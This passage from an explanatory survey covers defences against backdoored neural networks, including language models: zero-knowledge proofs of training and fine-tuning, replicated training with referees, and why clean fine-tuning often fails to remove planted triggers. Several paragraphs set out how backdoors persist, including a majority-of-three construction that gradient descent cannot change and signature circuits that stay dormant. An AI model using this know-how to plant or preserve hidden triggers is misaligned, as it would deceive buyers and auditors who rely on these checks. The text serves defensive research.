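| Poisoned training data | No effect | Stops it only if the agreed data are clean |
| Direction added to finished weights | No effect | Stops it only if the buyer checks the delivered weights |

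The last row matters because Choudhary and colleagues edit a model after someone else has trained it. The honest trainer's proof would still be valid, but for different weights, so the buyer has to recompute the delivered file's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the proof. Even an honest change of number format would make the fingerprints differ, which is a practical problem because current systems convert a model to whole or fixed-point numbers before proving anything about it (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

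These proofs still take a lot of time and memory. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves the steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves a large language model's weights fixed and trains only a small add-on. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report 122 to 249 seconds of proving per step on one data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one step uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the system handles one layer at a time. The proof also doesn't cover the training of the underlying model, which may already contain a backdoor.

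Proofs of full training have covered much smaller networks. Kaizen proves each step of gradient descent separately, then combines the proofs so that the final one stays short (*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, 2025). It takes about 15 minutes per training step on VGG-11, an image classifier, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

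Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by proving only how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, however long its training took. But this is still an accuracy test, so a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's texts happened to include a trigger.

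Checking training by repeating it takes less computation. In *Verde* (2025), several servers run the same training, and a referee settles any disagreement by narrowing it down to one training step and then to one operation in that step. This takes at least twice but less than ten times as much computation as ordinary training. The method works if at least one server is honest. However, if the dishonest trainer supplied the initial random weights, every honest server would reproduce the backdoor exactly.

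Trusted hardware is also fast, but Xia and colleagues note that it requires trust in the chip's maker. All these methods also assume that the client can specify the training in advance. A client who hires a company for its expertise may not know which program an honest company would run, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

### Why fine-tuning is not a general defence

A buyer can also continue training the delivered model on clean data, hoping to disrupt the backdoor. This takes little compute, but the mathematics of gradient descent gives reason to expect that it often won't work.

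Each step of gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weight vector by a linear combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are all orthogonal to the planted direction s, the weight vector's inner product with s never changes. Plain gradient descent would then leave a spike along s intact, although changes in later layers could weaken the trigger. If clean inputs have a component along s, training can alter the spike. This fits the results of Choudhary and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning weakened the trigger much more in ResNet-18 than in ViT, whose clean representations have a smaller component along s.

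The periodic backdoor should be more fragile, though nobody has tested this. With d = 10,000 and a trigger of length 20, each weight vector has a length of about 100. Moving it by only 0.125 towards an input of length 1 whose component along s is 0.1 would change its inner product with the trigger by 0.25, which is enough to stop the neuron's activation from reliably changing sign.

The persistence theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that no guarantee can cover every network. They turn any network built from threshold neurons, which output only 0 or 1, into one that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent can't change:

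1. Make three copies of the network and give each the same input.
2. Add a final neuron that outputs the majority of the three answers.

A new network can be built from three copies of the original, with a final neuron that outputs their majority answer. Changing any single weight in a copy can affect only that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final neuron's weights don't alter the majority either. The output's derivative with respect to every weight is therefore zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, whatever the training data or the measure of error, and any backdoor in the original network remains in the new one.

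This construction would be easy to notice, because fine-tuning the network would change nothing and its weights would contain three identical copies. The theorem also doesn't cover changing many weights at once or training a new network to imitate the old one on clean inputs. But signature backdoors can survive fine-tuning even without the three copies. Clean inputs never contain a valid signature, so if the added circuit ends in a ReLU or threshold neuron, it stays switched off and its weights get no updates.

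Pruning, clipping and added noise had mixed results against the backdoors of Eggen and colleagues. Karayalçin and colleagues had much better results against ordinary backdoors by removing a single direction from the weights, but their method required images containing the trigger.

Replacing the suspicious layers is more reliable than adjusting them. The attack by Choudhary and colleagues leaves the encoder unchanged, so a buyer could discard the fully connected layers and train new ones from random weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this means training only about 5,000 weights, and the new layer would contain no trace of the planted direction.

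This works only if the attacker left the encoder alone, which the buyer may have no way to check. Otherwise the buyer would have to retrain the whole network, which takes as much computation as the original training and doesn't help if the training data are poisoned.
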